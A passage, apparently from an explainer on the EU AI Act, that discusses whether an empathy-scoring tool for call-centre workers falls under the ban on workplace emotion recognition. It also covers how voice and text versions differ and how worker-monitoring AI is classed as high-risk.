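An empathy gauge is harder to classify. The ban probably applies if the gauge detects irritation in an agent's voice, but probably not if it counts sympathetic phrases in a transcript. A vendor could stay within the rule by switching from sound to text, but a supervisor would still be watching the agent's score. Data protection law still covers the text version, and the AI Act separately classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behavior as high-risk, which places stricter duties on its makers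 and users.
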